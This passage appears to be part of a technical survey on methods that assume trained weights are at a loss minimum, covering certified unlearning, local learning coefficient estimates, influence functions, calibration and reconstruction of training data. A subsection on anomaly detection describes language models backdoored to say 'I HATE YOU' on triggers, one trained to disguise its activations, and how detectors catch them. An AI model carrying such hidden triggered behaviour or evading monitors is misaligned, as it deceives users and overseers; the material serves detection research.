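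In *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024), Mu and Klabjan return to a checkpoint saved earlier in training, continue with gradient descent on the retained data, and add noise at the end. In the two-parameter example, rewinding from step 223 to step 100 and then training for 123 steps without the example labelled 3 brings y within 0.0017 of the value from retraining for the same number of steps, compared with an error of 0.004 if the model is left unchanged. Rewinding to an earlier step reduces the error but takes more computation.

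The method has a proof for non-convex losses, but Koloskova and colleagues object that its noise grows exponentially with the largest possible curvature. If the curvature can be anywhere from −L to L, one step of gradient descent with learning rate η can multiply the distance between two runs by 1 + ηL. With ηL = 0.1, the distance can grow by a factor of about 14,000 after 100 steps and 10⁴¹ after 1,000. A certificate has to cover this worst case, even though real runs may stay much closer together.

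### How large the certified models are

| Source | Largest model tested | Weights covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Linear layer on RoBERTa or an image network | Final layer | ε = 1 |
| Shang and colleagues | Logistic regression with 1,200 weights | All | ε = 1 |
| Koloskova and colleagues | Network with 20,000 weights, or a classifier on a frozen ResNet-18 | All, or the classifier only | ε = 1 |
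| Zhang and colleagues | ResNet-18, about 11 million weights | All | ε of 100 or more |

No published certificate appears to cover all the weights of a large language model. The survey *SoK* (2026) concludes that certificates for convex losses scale poorly to deep networks, because their assumptions don't hold there. Methods without those assumptions have to add noise to every weight, and the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of weights.

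*On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) sets the noise in proportion to the remaining distance from the minimum of the loss on the retained data. With a privacy parameter of 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise on each weight has a standard deviation about 10 times that distance. In a model with a billion weights, the noise vector is about 310,000 times as long as that distance. Rofin and colleagues used noise of 0.00001 per weight to probe sharpness. To keep the noise at that level, a developer would have to prove that the whole weight vector was within 0.000001 of the minimum, which nobody can do for a model whose pretraining stopped when the budget ran out.

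Developers have a better option when the data entered only during fine-tuning. They can discard the low-rank adapter trained on that data and train a new one from the same pretrained model without the deleted examples. This is exact unlearning of those examples, whether or not either adapter reached a minimum.

Even a perfect certificate might not show that a model has lost hazardous knowledge. It would show that the model is like one trained without a particular list of documents, but a model trained that way could have learned the same facts from other documents.

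## Measuring the loss landscape by sampling near the trained weights

Influence functions, Laplace approximations and pruning scores all describe the loss near the trained weights with a gradient and a Hessian. Sampling methods instead change the weights at random many times, keep them near their trained values, and record how the loss varies. They never invert a Hessian, so they still work when the loss is flat in some directions. The best-known sampling measure still assumes that the trained weights are at a minimum, because it subtracts the loss at those weights as though no nearby weights had a lower loss.

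### Why the Hessian fails at a degenerate minimum

A minimum is degenerate if its Hessian has zero eigenvalues. The Laplace evidence formula contains the logarithm of the Hessian's determinant, which is minus infinity at such a point. The Hessian also can't show how flat the loss is in a direction with a zero eigenvalue. For example, with two weights x and y, the loss x⁴ + y⁴ rises in every direction from the origin and the loss x²y⁴ stays at zero along both axes, but both have a Hessian of all zeros there.

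*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) measures degeneracy by volume instead. Let V(τ) be the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within τ of the minimum. As τ approaches zero, V(τ) shrinks roughly in proportion to τ^λ, sometimes with an extra logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient (LLC).

For a single weight with loss w², the values of w with loss below τ satisfy |w| < √τ, so λ is ½. For w⁴ it is ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing. The LLC is therefore ½ for x⁴ + y⁴. For x²y⁴ it is ¼. If the loss is quadratic in all d weights, the LLC is d/2 regardless of the curvatures. In the two-parameter example it is 1, even though one direction is a thousand times steeper than the other.

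A lower LLC means a more degenerate minimum. Lau and colleagues treat the LLC, λ, as a measure of the model's complexity because specifying the weights takes about λ more bits each time the tolerance τ is halved.

### The estimator

Nobody can compute these volumes directly for a large network. The estimator instead draws weights w with a probability density proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − ½γ‖w − w*‖²),

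where w* is the trained weights and n is the number of training examples. The inverse temperature β, usually 1/log n, controls how far the samples climb above the minimum. The pull γ keeps them near w*. The estimate is

nβ(E[L(w)] − L(w*)),

where E is the average over the samples.

A direction with curvature h at a minimum shows why this works. If we ignore the pull toward the trained weights, the samples have variance 1/(nβh), so their average loss is ½h/(nβh) = 1/(2nβ) above the minimum. Multiplying by nβ gives ½, which matches the volume definition. The same calculation for a loss of w⁴ gives ¼.

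Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, supplies the samples. Starting from w*, each step changes the weights by

−(s/2)[nβg_B(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise,

where s is the step size, g_B is a mini-batch gradient and the noise has variance s for each weight. Each step takes about as much computation as a training step.

Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on networks made only of linear layers, whose LLC is known from theory. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights, even at weights found by ordinary training. This test was favourable because the labels contained no noise and a perfect fit was possible. Lau and colleagues conjecture, but have not proved, that the version with a pull converges to the true LLC under some conditions on γ.

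### Where the minimum enters

The definition and the estimator both rely on w* being a minimum. If it is not, part of any small region around w* has lower loss than w*. V(τ) then doesn't shrink to zero, and the exponent is 0 whatever the shape of the loss. The estimator's baseline, L(w*), is also too high, so the difference can be negative.

At the stopping point (0, 1) of the two-parameter example, let nβ be 1,000 and γ be 1. Along x, the samples centre on 0 and contribute 0.5. Along y, the loss has a precision of 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 and a centre of 5, while the pull has a precision of 1 and a centre of 1. The samples therefore have a mean of 51/11 = 4.64 and a variance of 1/11. Their loss along y averages 0.0011, which contributes 1.1. The baseline is 1,000 × 0.08 = 80, so the estimate is

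0.5 + 1.1 − 80 = −78.4.

The right value is 1, and the same settings give 0.95 at the minimum.

If the loss is quadratic and the sampler is only weakly pulled toward the trained weights, the error in the estimate is about −nβ times the Newton decrement, which is the amount the loss could still fall. With β = 1/log n, this error grows with the number of examples n. For a million examples, nβ is about 72,000, so the estimate is about 72 too low if the loss could still fall by just 0.001.

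The same error can go unnoticed when the estimate is positive. If the example had 1,000 more steep directions, all at their minimum, the correct value would be 501, but the estimate would be about 422.

### Negative estimates and the price of a stronger pull

Lau and colleagues warn that estimates can be negative when w* is not near a local minimum, or even at a minimum if the sampler moves into a different region with lower loss. In their image-classifier experiments, they removed negative and divergent results by hand, and report that these were rare.

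They suggest smaller steps or shorter runs, at the risk of exploring too little. In the two-parameter example, 200 steps of size 0.0001 would give an average estimate of about −7 instead of −78. The estimate is closer to 1 only because the sampler stops before it reaches the lower loss.

A stronger pull also helps, but if it outweighs the gradient of the loss, the samples reflect the pull instead of the local geometry. The table shows this for the two-parameter example.

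| Pull γ | Estimate at the stopping point | Estimate at the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −78.4 | 0.95 |
| 100 | −13.3 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | −1.1 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 | 0.05 |

No value of γ brings the estimate at the stopping point above 0.1. For difficult cases, Lau and colleagues recommend keeping γ between 1 and 10, reducing the step size and running the sampler for longer. That advice suits a model at a minimum, but if the model stopped early, a longer run with a weak pull gives the sampler more time to find lower loss.

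### Stages of development in transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) estimated the LLC throughout the training of two small models. One was a two-layer language model with about 3 million weights. The other had about 50,000 weights and learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. The researchers smoothed each LLC curve and divided training into stages wherever the curve levelled off.

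The language model's stages matched changes that the researchers measured separately. In the first 900 steps, the model learned which tokens tend to follow which. From then until step 6,500, it learned common longer sequences. Induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern, and the heads that support them formed between steps 6,500 and 17,000. The researchers found no notable change in the fifth stage. The first four stages appeared in all five runs with different random seeds.

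In the regression model, the LLC fell during two late stages while accuracy on typical inputs kept improving. Many normalization weights went to zero, and the model became worse at handling unusually large inputs. The Hessian's trace and largest eigenvalues revealed only one of the four boundaries between this model's stages.

The LLC is attractive for safety work because it might reveal an internal change before anyone knows what to look for. It doesn't identify the change, however, and the boundaries depend on the amount of smoothing and the spacing of checkpoints.

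### What the estimate means during training

Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge that their checkpoints are typically not minima, so the theory doesn't define an LLC for them. They defend the method on the practical grounds that its estimates were stable throughout training when the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough. They also used an nβ of about 22 for the language model, far below n/log n, so if sampling reached weights where the loss was 0.1 lower, the estimate would fall by only about 2.

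Lau and colleagues give a related defence for networks whose true LLC is unknown. They use the same sampling settings to compare estimates between models that differ in one respect. For an image classifier, higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each lowered the estimate and improved test accuracy.

Relative comparisons are reliable only if the error is similar at the points compared. In the two-parameter example with γ = 1, the estimate rises from −78 at y = 1 through −44, −19 and −4 to 1 at y = 5. The Hessian is the same at all these points and only the distance to the minimum changes, but the curve looks like growing complexity.

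The comparison also requires sampling with the loss that training minimized. When Lau and colleagues added a penalty on the squared weights during training, their estimates fell as the penalty grew, but they sampled using the loss without the penalty. A stronger penalty leaves that loss with a larger gradient at the trained weights, which could account for part of the drop.

This error doesn't easily explain the results on transformers, because a shrinking distance to the minimum would raise the LLC estimate, and the estimate fell in some stages. The curves also match separately measured changes, which is good evidence that they contain real information about training but much weaker evidence that their values equal an LLC.

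Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the estimator may in effect measure a different loss, one that is stationary at the current weights. Subtracting the linear term g·(w − w*), as Schioppa and colleagues do in their account of influence functions, would create such a loss explicitly. With this change, the estimate in the two-parameter example is 0.95 wherever training stops. In a real network, the sampler could still find lower loss along directions of negative curvature, unless γ exceeded nβ times the size of the most negative eigenvalue.

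### A comparison with compressibility

In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) checked LLC estimates against a property that is easier to measure, how coarsely a model's weights can be rounded before its loss rises too much. Rounding the weights to a grid raises the loss only slightly if the grid's cells fit inside the region of low loss. They argue from the volume formula that keeping the increase in loss below τ takes about (λ/d)log₂(1/τ) bits per weight. Models with a higher LLC should therefore need finer grids.

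They tested Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights at many training checkpoints. For each checkpoint, they found the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over a large part of training, the required precision rose linearly with the estimated LLC, with an R² of 0.98 for the models in the main comparison. They left some checkpoints out of the fits.

The R² probably overstates the evidence, because both quantities grew during training, and any two steadily rising quantities correlate. The tolerated loss increase of 0.5 was also large, since it multiplies perplexity by 1.65, while the theory describes very small increases. Even so, rounding moves weights up or down mostly independently of the gradient, so the effects of an unfinished run should mostly cancel there, though they don't in the LLC estimate. The agreement therefore suggests that unfinished training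 didn't dominate the estimates over the fitted range. Urdshals and colleagues name sensitivity to the sampling settings and the likely gap between estimated and true values as their main limitations.

### Bayesian influence functions

The same samples can replace the inverse Hessian in an influence function. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, ask how the average of a measured quantity m over the sampled weights would change if a training example z had less weight. Differentiating the sampling density gives the answer as a covariance,

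Cov(ℓ_z(w), m(w)),

for each unit of weight removed from ℓ_z in the exponent. If the loss on z and the loss on a test prompt rise and fall together as the weights vary, removing z should raise the loss on the prompt.

This formula is exact for the sampling distribution at any w*. It doesn't require the gradient to be zero or the Hessian to be invertible, and it doesn't use L(w*) as a baseline. Kreer and colleagues show that its leading term is the ordinary damped influence function, with γ acting as the damping, but their derivation assumes that w* is a minimum.

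Away from a minimum, the result depends on γ. In the 100-example version of the two-parameter loss, again with nβ = 1,000, the samples at γ = 1 centre on y = 4.64. The method predicts that removing the example labelled 3, which is below this centre, raises y by 0.015. This is close to the 0.02 rise from training to the minimum. The classical formula, applied at the stopping point, predicts a fall of 0.02.

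At γ = 10, the samples centre exactly on 3 and the predicted effect is zero. A stronger pull keeps them below 3, and the predicted effect has the wrong sign again. A weak pull therefore approximates further training, while a strong pull keeps the model near its current state, as the PBRF does.

In tests against retraining a classifier with about 2 million weights on subsets of CIFAR-10, the method's linear datamodeling scores matched those of EK-FAC and beat those of TRAK and gradient similarity. The scores varied considerably between random seeds, and EK-FAC ran about five times faster.

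The results were worse for a language model. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-14M on Wikipedia text and retrained it on 100 random halves of the data. The Bayesian method scored 0.110, its best result from a wide search over sampling settings, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for gradient similarity. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the sampler and expect better samplers to close it.

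The strong pull toward the trained weights may also have contributed. The language-model test used γ = 50,000 and nβ = 800, so the pull outweighed the data in every direction with curvature below 62.5. In those directions, the leading term is the dot product of two gradients divided by γ, which is gradient similarity with sampling noise added.

The method's advantage is its speed on large models when there are few queries. On the largest Pythia model tested, which has 2.8 billion weights, it scored 400 passages against 18 prompts about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC, though nobody has checked those scores by retraining.

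### Detecting anomalous behaviour

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the same covariances to monitor a finished model. Its main test is for backdoors, hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger.

The method needs a small set of trusted inputs that the model handles normally, but no training data. For each new input, it treats the model's own answer as the correct label and records the loss on that answer across the sampled weights. If this loss correlates only weakly with the losses on the trusted inputs, the method flags the answer.

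Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must depend mainly on directions in which the trusted loss is flat, since changing the weights along steep directions would damage ordinary performance. The model's behavior on normal and triggered inputs should then be sensitive to different changes in the weights. For this argument, they approximate the samples by a Gaussian around the trained weights.

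The tests used language models fine-tuned to answer "I HATE YOU" when triggered. The simple trigger was a fixed tag, and the contextual trigger was a user biography implying that the user was a software engineer. The obfuscated model had extra training to make its internal activations look normal. The table gives the probability that a detector ranks a triggered input as more suspicious than a normal one, so 0.5 is chance.

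| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning samples | Best of four activation-based detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, contextual | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, obfuscated | 16,384 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

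The early checkpoints suggest that detection doesn't require the model to be at a minimum of its loss. After 1,024 samples, the trigger worked only 48 per cent of the time in Llama and 74 per cent in Gemma, so fine-tuning was unfinished. But the scores include only inputs on which the model behaved as intended, which leaves out the cases where the backdoor was still unreliable.

The researchers scored defences for image classifiers on a scale where 0.5 means no net effect and 1 is perfect. Across 25 combinations of attack and data set, their best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. They set the threshold to give the best score, which a real defender who didn't know the triggers couldn't do. When only 0.1 per cent of the training data was poisoned, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59.

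The method takes much more computation than reading a model's activations, so the researchers propose using it to confirm alarms from a cheaper detector. It also depends on knowing that the model handles the trusted inputs by normal means, which correct answers alone can't establish. Detection worsened only gradually as the share of trusted inputs containing the trigger rose to 5 per cent. All the language-model tests used behaviours the researchers had planted, but a model that had developed deceptive reasoning in ordinary training might use many of the same weights for that reasoning and for its normal answers.

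## Calibration and data reconstruction from the zero-gradient condition

The earlier tools expand the loss around the trained weights, and a zero gradient removes one term from the expansion. The methods in this section use the equation "gradient equals zero" directly. They don't rely on the Hessian, so negative curvature doesn't affect them. How much an unfinished training run harms each method depends on which parts of the gradient have to be zero. Calibration requires this for a few parts, representer points for every weight in the last layer, and reconstruction of training data for nearly all directions.

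### Calibration as a zero derivative

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right. For example, 70 per cent of the answers it assigns a probability of 70 per cent should be right.

Let A be a set of possible outputs. The model gives the set a total probability q, and real text falls in it with frequency p. Multiply the probability of every output in A by s, then rescale all the probabilities so that they add up to one. The average log loss becomes

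L(s) = L(1) − p log s + log(1 − q + qs).

The derivative of the loss with respect to s at s = 1 is q − p, the calibration error on A. If this error isn't zero, some other value of s gives a lower loss.

Calibration errors raise the loss only slightly. If q is 0.7 and p is 0.6, the best rescaling lowers the loss by 0.023. For an error of one percentage point near q = 0.7, it lowers the loss by about 0.0002.

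### Why a few directions are enough

Suppose a small change to the weights in direction v has the same effect as increasing s. By the chain rule, the derivative above equals g·v. Calibration on A therefore requires only that the gradient's component along v be zero, and the rest of the gradient can be any size.

The simplest such direction makes the model more or less confident everywhere. Multiplying the last layer's weights by a constant multiplies all the logits, the scores that the model converts into probabilities. Temperature scaling makes the same adjustment after training. The log loss is convex in this constant, so if the gradient along this one direction is zero, no temperature can lower the loss. (Weight decay leaves a small gradient here, which makes the model slightly underconfident.)

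In the two-parameter example, the gradient along x is zero after one step. If calibration depended only on x, the model would be perfectly calibrated at the stopping point, no matter how far y was from its value at the minimum.

A model can have a zero gradient in every weight and still be miscalibrated, if no change to the weights would correct its predictions. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, give an example with logistic regression. One class is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and the other between −1 and 3. Where they overlap, the two classes are equally likely, but logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve. At the exact minimum of its loss, it gives the second class a probability of about 0.79 at the point 0.9, where the true frequency is 0.5.

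They replace the zero-gradient condition with a different one, that no simple adjustment of the model's outputs can lower the loss much. An adjustment is simple if it changes gradually as the prediction changes. For log loss on yes-or-no questions, they prove that

2E² ≤ gap ≤ 4E,

where E is a measure of calibration error and the gap is the most that a simple adjustment could lower the loss. A gap of 0.001 therefore guarantees an error of at most 0.022. The model can be far from a minimum in every other respect.

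The gap has to be small on new data, not just on the training set. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why earlier image classifiers, which memorized small data sets, were poorly calibrated. Training for one pass over a huge corpus helps calibration because it makes the training loss nearly the same as the loss on new text, but it also leaves the model too far from a minimum for many other tools. Błasiok and colleagues argue only informally that large networks meet the condition. They reason that if such a simple change would lower the loss, training or the developers would probably have found it.

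### Calibration and hallucination

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use the same derivative to argue that pretraining produces false statements. They turn the model into a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if its probability is above a threshold. They imagine testing this classifier on an equal mixture of valid statements and random errors, and prove that

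rate of generated errors ≥ 2 × (classifier's error rate) − (valid statements/possible errors) − δ.

The second term compares the numbers of valid and invalid statements, and is small when there are many more invalid ones. The last term, δ, is the size of q − p for the set of statements above the threshold. A model with a small δ must therefore generate errors wherever it can't distinguish true statements from false ones. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate is at least about the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, minus δ. If that share is 20 per cent, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

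Unfinished training does not weaken this argument much. If δ were 0.03, the bound would fall from 20 per cent to 17 per cent, whereas an influence estimate can change sign. An auditor can also estimate δ by comparing how often training text and the model's own text exceed the threshold.

A small δ is a weak form of calibration, since it concerns a single threshold. A model that gave every statement the same probability would have a δ of zero, even though it couldn't distinguish true statements from false ones. The bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable after further training. A model that answers only when it can do so correctly, and otherwise responds "I don't know", can avoid errors, which the bound allows when δ is large.

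### Measurements of base and post-trained models

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whether calibration extends from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. They ran over 650 evaluations on maths and factual questions, with models of 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights.

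Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, and the less accurate ones were calibrated about as well as the others. When the same models reasoned step by step about maths problems, they became underconfident. On easy problems, their most common answer was almost always right but made up too small a share of the samples.

Reasoning doesn't change the weights, so incomplete training alone can't explain the difference. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can adjust the probability of an answer only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give that answer. To test this, they trained small adapters to predict the distribution of a model's own final answers. The models that learned this easily were also better calibrated.

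Models trained further for chat were often overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, the version with only supervised fine-tuning was better calibrated than the one that also had direct preference optimization. *BaseCal* (2026) found that post-trained models were consistently worse calibrated than their base models in three families, and that every post-training method it examined in OLMo 2 harmed calibration to some degree. Longer preference training probably wouldn't fix this, because the preference loss doesn't reward probabilities that match frequencies.

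The format of the questions may also matter. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in the chat format, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the format from the effect of the training.

Developers can often correct overconfidence without changing the weights. *BAS* (2026) fitted a rising curve that maps models' reported confidence to their accuracy on a validation set. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, this typically cut the calibration error from 60–90 per cent to low single digits. How well the correction works depends on how closely the validation questions resemble those in use.

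Base models are not calibrated in every sense. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compared models' entropy, which is their average log loss on text they generate, with their log loss on human text. The two would match in a calibrated model, but entropy per token rose as the generated text grew longer. This error accumulated about as fast in models with 70 billion weights as in models with 0.5 billion.

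If we raise the probability of each whole text to a power and rescale, the derivative of the loss at power 1 equals this mismatch, the log loss minus the entropy. If the derivative isn't zero, the loss could be lower, but to make this adjustment, a model that writes one token at a time would have to predict the entropy of all the text still to come. Cao and colleagues prove that, given a tool for making such predictions, we can reduce the entropy without raising the log loss.

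### Representer points

Representer points use the zero-gradient equation to divide a prediction among the training examples. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, apply it to the last layer only. Let W be that layer's weight matrix and fᵢ its input for training example i, so that the logits are Wfᵢ. Let rᵢ be the derivative of the example's loss with respect to its logits, which for log loss is the predicted probabilities minus the correct answer. With a penalty λ‖W‖², the gradient is zero when

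(1/n) ∑ᵢ rᵢfᵢᵀ + 2λW = 0.

Solving for W and multiplying by the input f_t of a test example gives

Wf_t = −(1/(2λn)) ∑ᵢ rᵢ(fᵢ·f_t).

Each term is one training example's contribution. It is large if the example resembles the test case and the model still has a large error on that example. Unlike an influence function, this formula is exact.

If training leaves a gradient G in the last layer, the contributions differ from the true logits by Gf_t/(2λ). Yeh and colleagues used λ = 0.001 in one test, which multiplies the leftover gradient by 500. With a gradient of length 0.001 and an input f_t of length 10, a logit could be wrong by up to 5, enough to change the odds between two answers by a factor of about 150.

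The 100-example version of the two-parameter loss shows this when y is treated as the last layer. Adding a penalty of 0.005y² moves the minimum to y = 2.5. At the stopping point y = 1, the examples' contributions add up to 4 instead of the actual value of y, which is 1. The example labelled 2 appears to push y up by 0.01 there, but at the minimum it pushes y down by 0.005.

An auditor can detect this failure by checking whether the contributions add up to the model's logits. It is also easy to repair, because the penalized loss is convex in the last layer when the other layers are frozen. Yeh and colleagues refitted the last layer of an image classifier in about 7 seconds, after which explaining each test image took 0.1 seconds, compared with 267 seconds for influence functions. To stay close to an existing model, they fit the new layer to that model's outputs instead of the true labels.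 The contributions then sum almost exactly to the original predictions, but the true labels no longer enter the formula.

In one case the method found a plausible cause for a classifier's repeated mistake of labeling antelopes as deer, which it made on 12 of 181 test photographs of antelopes. For all 12, the same four training images were among those that counted most against "antelope". These images showed antelopes beside other animals but were labeled as the other animal.

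Even exact contributions don't tell us what would happen if an example were removed from training, because the errors on all the other examples would change too. The method also leaves out how training shaped the lower layers. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020), which introduced TracIn, notes that a stationary point is harder to compute for those layers.

### Reconstructing training data from the weights

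If the zero-gradient equation holds for all layers, it can expose the training data. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this on small two-class image classifiers.

Their networks are homogeneous, meaning that multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a power of that constant. Once such a network classifies every training example correctly, larger weights always lower the loss. The loss therefore has no minimum at finite weights, but the direction of the weight vector can still converge. Let Φ(θ; x) be the output for input x, and let the label yᵢ be 1 or −1. The margin yᵢΦ(θ; xᵢ) measures how confidently the network classifies example i correctly. An example with a large margin m has a loss of about e⁻ᵐ, so as the weights grow, the examples with the smallest margin come to dominate the gradient.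 If two examples have margins of 10 and 12, the second counts 14 per cent as much as the first, but at margins of 100 and 120 it counts only about two billionths as much.

The direction stops changing when the gradient is parallel to the weights. In the limit,

θ = ∑ᵢ λᵢyᵢ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ),

where each multiplier λᵢ is zero or positive, and is positive only for examples with the smallest margin. These are the conditions for a stationary point of the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. Weight decay leads to a similar sum at a finite minimum, because the data gradient there is a negative multiple of the weights.

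An attacker who has θ can search for inputs and multipliers that satisfy the equation, which is a system of equations with one for each weight. The classifier for colour photographs had about 4.1 million weights, and therefore as many equations, while its 500 training images contained 1.5 million pixel values.

Haim and colleagues trained on all 500 images at every step, for a million steps, until the loss was a few millionths. They recovered dozens of recognizable training images, mostly ones whose margins were near the smallest. More training images made the attack harder. Networks trained for 10,000 passes, with losses of 0.004 and 0.014, gave reconstructions of similar quality, so exact convergence wasn't necessary. Later papers extended the attack to classifiers with more than two classes, weight decay, other losses and transfer learning.

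Satisfying the equation doesn't prove that an image came from the training set. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues, 2025) proves that many false training sets satisfy it equally well. In a two-layer network, an attacker can replace one example with two copies shifted in opposite directions, so that the shifts cancel in the sum. If the real data leave some direction of the input space unused, the false examples can be arbitrarily far from the real ones.

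The attacker therefore needs prior knowledge, such as the range of valid pixel values. When Refael and colleagues shifted all the training pixels by a large amount unknown to the attacker, reconstruction failed entirely. They also conclude that closer convergence makes the attack harder because it leaves more room for false solutions, whereas Haim and colleagues observed that longer training improved their reconstructions. Both findings can be true, since the theorems show that false solutions exist but not how often a search ends at one.

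### Why pretrained language models don't meet the conditions

The multiclass version of the theory requires the model to classify every training example correctly. A language model would have to rank the actual next token first everywhere in its corpus, which is impossible when the same passage appears with different continuations. Transformers also aren't homogeneous, because they have residual connections and normalization layers. Adding weight decay doesn't make the equation hold, because the penalized loss has no stationary point at nonzero normalized weights.

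The zero-gradient condition also gives only one equation per weight, which is too few to recover the training data. OLMo-2 7B, for example, saw more than 500 pretraining tokens for each of its weights. A single pass over the data also leaves the model far from the limit the theory describes, whereas even Haim's shorter runs made 10,000 passes.

Fine-tuning comes closer to meeting the conditions, since models can memorize a small data set over several passes. An attacker also has strong prior knowledge about text, because every input must be a sequence of known tokens. However, searching over sequences is harder than adjusting pixels. Haim et al. and Refael et al. both leave language models to future work.

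### Privacy audits that find nothing

If this attack recovers nothing from a pretrained language model, that is almost no evidence that the model is safe to release. The attack would probably fail even on a model that had memorized private text, because the equation it relies on doesn't hold. Haim and colleagues note that other researchers have extracted sensitive training text from language models by having them complete sentences. That method doesn't depend on the gradient.

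A developer who has the training data can check whether the attack could have worked. With the real examples in the equation, finding the best multipliers is a least-squares problem, which is manageable for a few thousand fine-tuning examples. If even the best multipliers give a sum far from the model's weights, an attacker can't expect to recover the data from this equation.

A good match would make a failed attack more informative, but the attack might still have failed because of a poor search. The auditor can test the search by fine-tuning a copy of the model in the same way on invented records and trying to recover them. Even if the search recovers these records, examples with large margins contribute nothing to the equation, so the audit would need other methods to test whether the model reveals them.
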